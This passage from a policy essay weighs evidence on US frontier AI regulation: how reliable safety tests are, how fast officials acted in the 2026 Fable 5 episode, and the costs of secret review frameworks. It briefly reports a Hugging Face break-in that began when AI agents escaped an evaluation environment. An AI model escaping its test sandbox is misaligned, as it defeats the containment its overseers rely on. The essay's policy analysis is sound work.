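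All this is fairly strong evidence that incentives alone are not enough for the largest risks, but it doesn't show how far short they fall. A few years without a catastrophe won't show that either, because even if the risk were 5% a year, three years would pass without one about 86% of the time.

### Are the tests good enough to regulate by?

Nobody yet has a test for biological weapons or loss of control that the law could fairly use as a pass mark. NIST's account of the field supports Rinehart's caution here. State legislators have also struggled to require outside testing. New York's RAISE Act originally required it, but the sponsors removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage. CSIS reads this as a lack of agreement about what third-party evaluation should do, although opposition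 can also reflect a wish to avoid scrutiny.

Weak tests are as good a reason to distrust voluntary testing as mandatory testing. If a biological test is too unreliable to justify blocking a model, it is also too unreliable to reassure the public that the model is safe. The Washington Examiner article says CAISI's agreements give some confidence that someone has independently validated companies' safety claims, but that confidence is justified only to the extent that the tests are reliable.

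Many useful rules don't depend on difficult tests. An examiner can check whether a company isolated its test environment, restricted access to its model weights, and ran the evaluations it promised, without forecasting what the model might do. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly distinguishes testing a model, which can reveal that it crossed a danger threshold while the company did nothing, from inspecting the company, which can reveal that it never ran the test. The Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation that agents were not supposed to be able to escape, and a competent inspection beforehand might have found the hole.

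One part of the group's own plan relies too heavily on the tests. If officials and a company disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the plan would halt further development or deployment until they settle the question. Because the measurements are so poor, such disputes could be common and long. For example, Anthropic and the administration never publicly agreed on how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. A better rule might require stronger safeguards during a dispute and reserve a full halt for cases where the possible harm is extreme.

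Poor tests are also a reason to invest in better ones. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that American leadership will require breakthroughs in testing and securing models, and they reject the old assumption that government testing must come at the expense of progress. Funding for this work is one of the few things that someone who cares only about beating China and someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe could both support.

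There is therefore strong evidence against setting a legal pass mark for tests of biological or loss-of-control risk, but much weaker evidence against requiring companies to run tests, publish the results and let someone check their methods.

### Can the government act in time without a statute?

The administration's best evidence is the Fable 5 episode, in which officials restricted the model three days after its launch, faster than most regulators act even with a clear statute. They then got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before its general release. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and the events of June give some support to the idea that a determined executive can restrain AI developers without a clear statute.

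But both cases were fairly easy. The companies were American, their products were public or about to be, and they cooperated. Another company had found the Fable 5 problem and reported it. The cases don't show what officials would do about a dangerous model that a company used only internally, or how long an uncooperative company could resist them in court.

Without a statute, action also depends on whether the president wants to act. In the same week that the president praised his own strength as a guardrail, he called the warnings about AI a "hoax". A future president might be more cautious, or might use the same informal powers to punish a company for its politics. The James Madison Institute's warning about power that a later administration inherits applies equally to power that no statute defines.

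Congress has also been slow. It had passed no frontier safety law by the end of September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. Senator Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the vote. The Senate might well pass something then, but it would be writing the law in the middle of a crisis. Cruz objected to Senator Warner's bill partly because Congress "must not legislate" on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and the risk of haste is a good reason to write the law before an emergency.

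In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock give another reason to prepare early: experts often misjudge exponential growth until it is too late to respond well. In early 2020, some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25% a year, a rate that makes an industry more than nine times as large in ten years. Winter and Bullock chose examples that suit their argument, and many technologies have disappointed their enthusiasts. But Mythos surprised an administration that had spent months dismissing such risks.

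A statute could start with a weaker power than banning models. The senators negotiating with Cruz have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). An official who could request that proof early would be less likely to need an emergency order later.

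The two episodes in June are decent evidence that officials can act quickly once they know about a problem, but they are too few to show that officials usually will. The stronger argument for a statute is that officials might not find out in time, because voluntary testing lets a company decide what to show them.

### Does unwritten discretion cost more than a clear law?

Some longtime opponents of AI regulation have sided with safety advocates on this question. In 2025, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity supported the moratorium, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups". In September 2026, it signed a letter asking the president to publish the secret framework for reviewing new models. The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, also signed, as did Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The signatories, including Americans for Responsible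 Innovation, warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

This is the argument start-ups make against regulation, applied here to a voluntary program. A small developer cannot hire a lawyer to interpret a document it has never seen, or lobby to change it, as it could with a bad statute.

In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted that the order's review periods and trusted partners could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". The Association for Competitive Technology, an industry group, acknowledged the order's attempts to keep the review voluntary and hoped it would stay that way. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases based on unspecified criteria. The public record clearly supports this claim only for June.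 *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House about the framework in October.

Nobody has published a good estimate of what this uncertainty costs. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue lost a tenth of its sales for 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 controls, it would lose roughly $99 million, enough to pay for many safety frameworks and audits. A company can also budget for an annual audit, but it can't budget for an unexpected letter that closes its main product.

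A clear law would be far more burdensome than the present system if, for example, it made every new model wait a year for approval. Companies that pass through informal review without delay may also prefer it to quarterly paperwork. And a statute can leave officials plenty of discretion. According to Roll Call, Cruz complained that Warner's bill would give too much authority to its new safety board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

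The evidence that letting officials decide in secret does more harm than a narrow, published law is mostly indirect, but it is persuasive because it comes partly from people with strong reason to dislike a new law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who wants mandatory testing, is glad the administration already does some testing informally but wants to "put a little more process around it". Trahan wants the work done in the Commerce Department, where the public can see it, instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus". Similarly, Cruz's judges and Americans for Responsible Innovation's 72-hour limit would both make officials who want to stop a model explain themselves to someone outside the administration.
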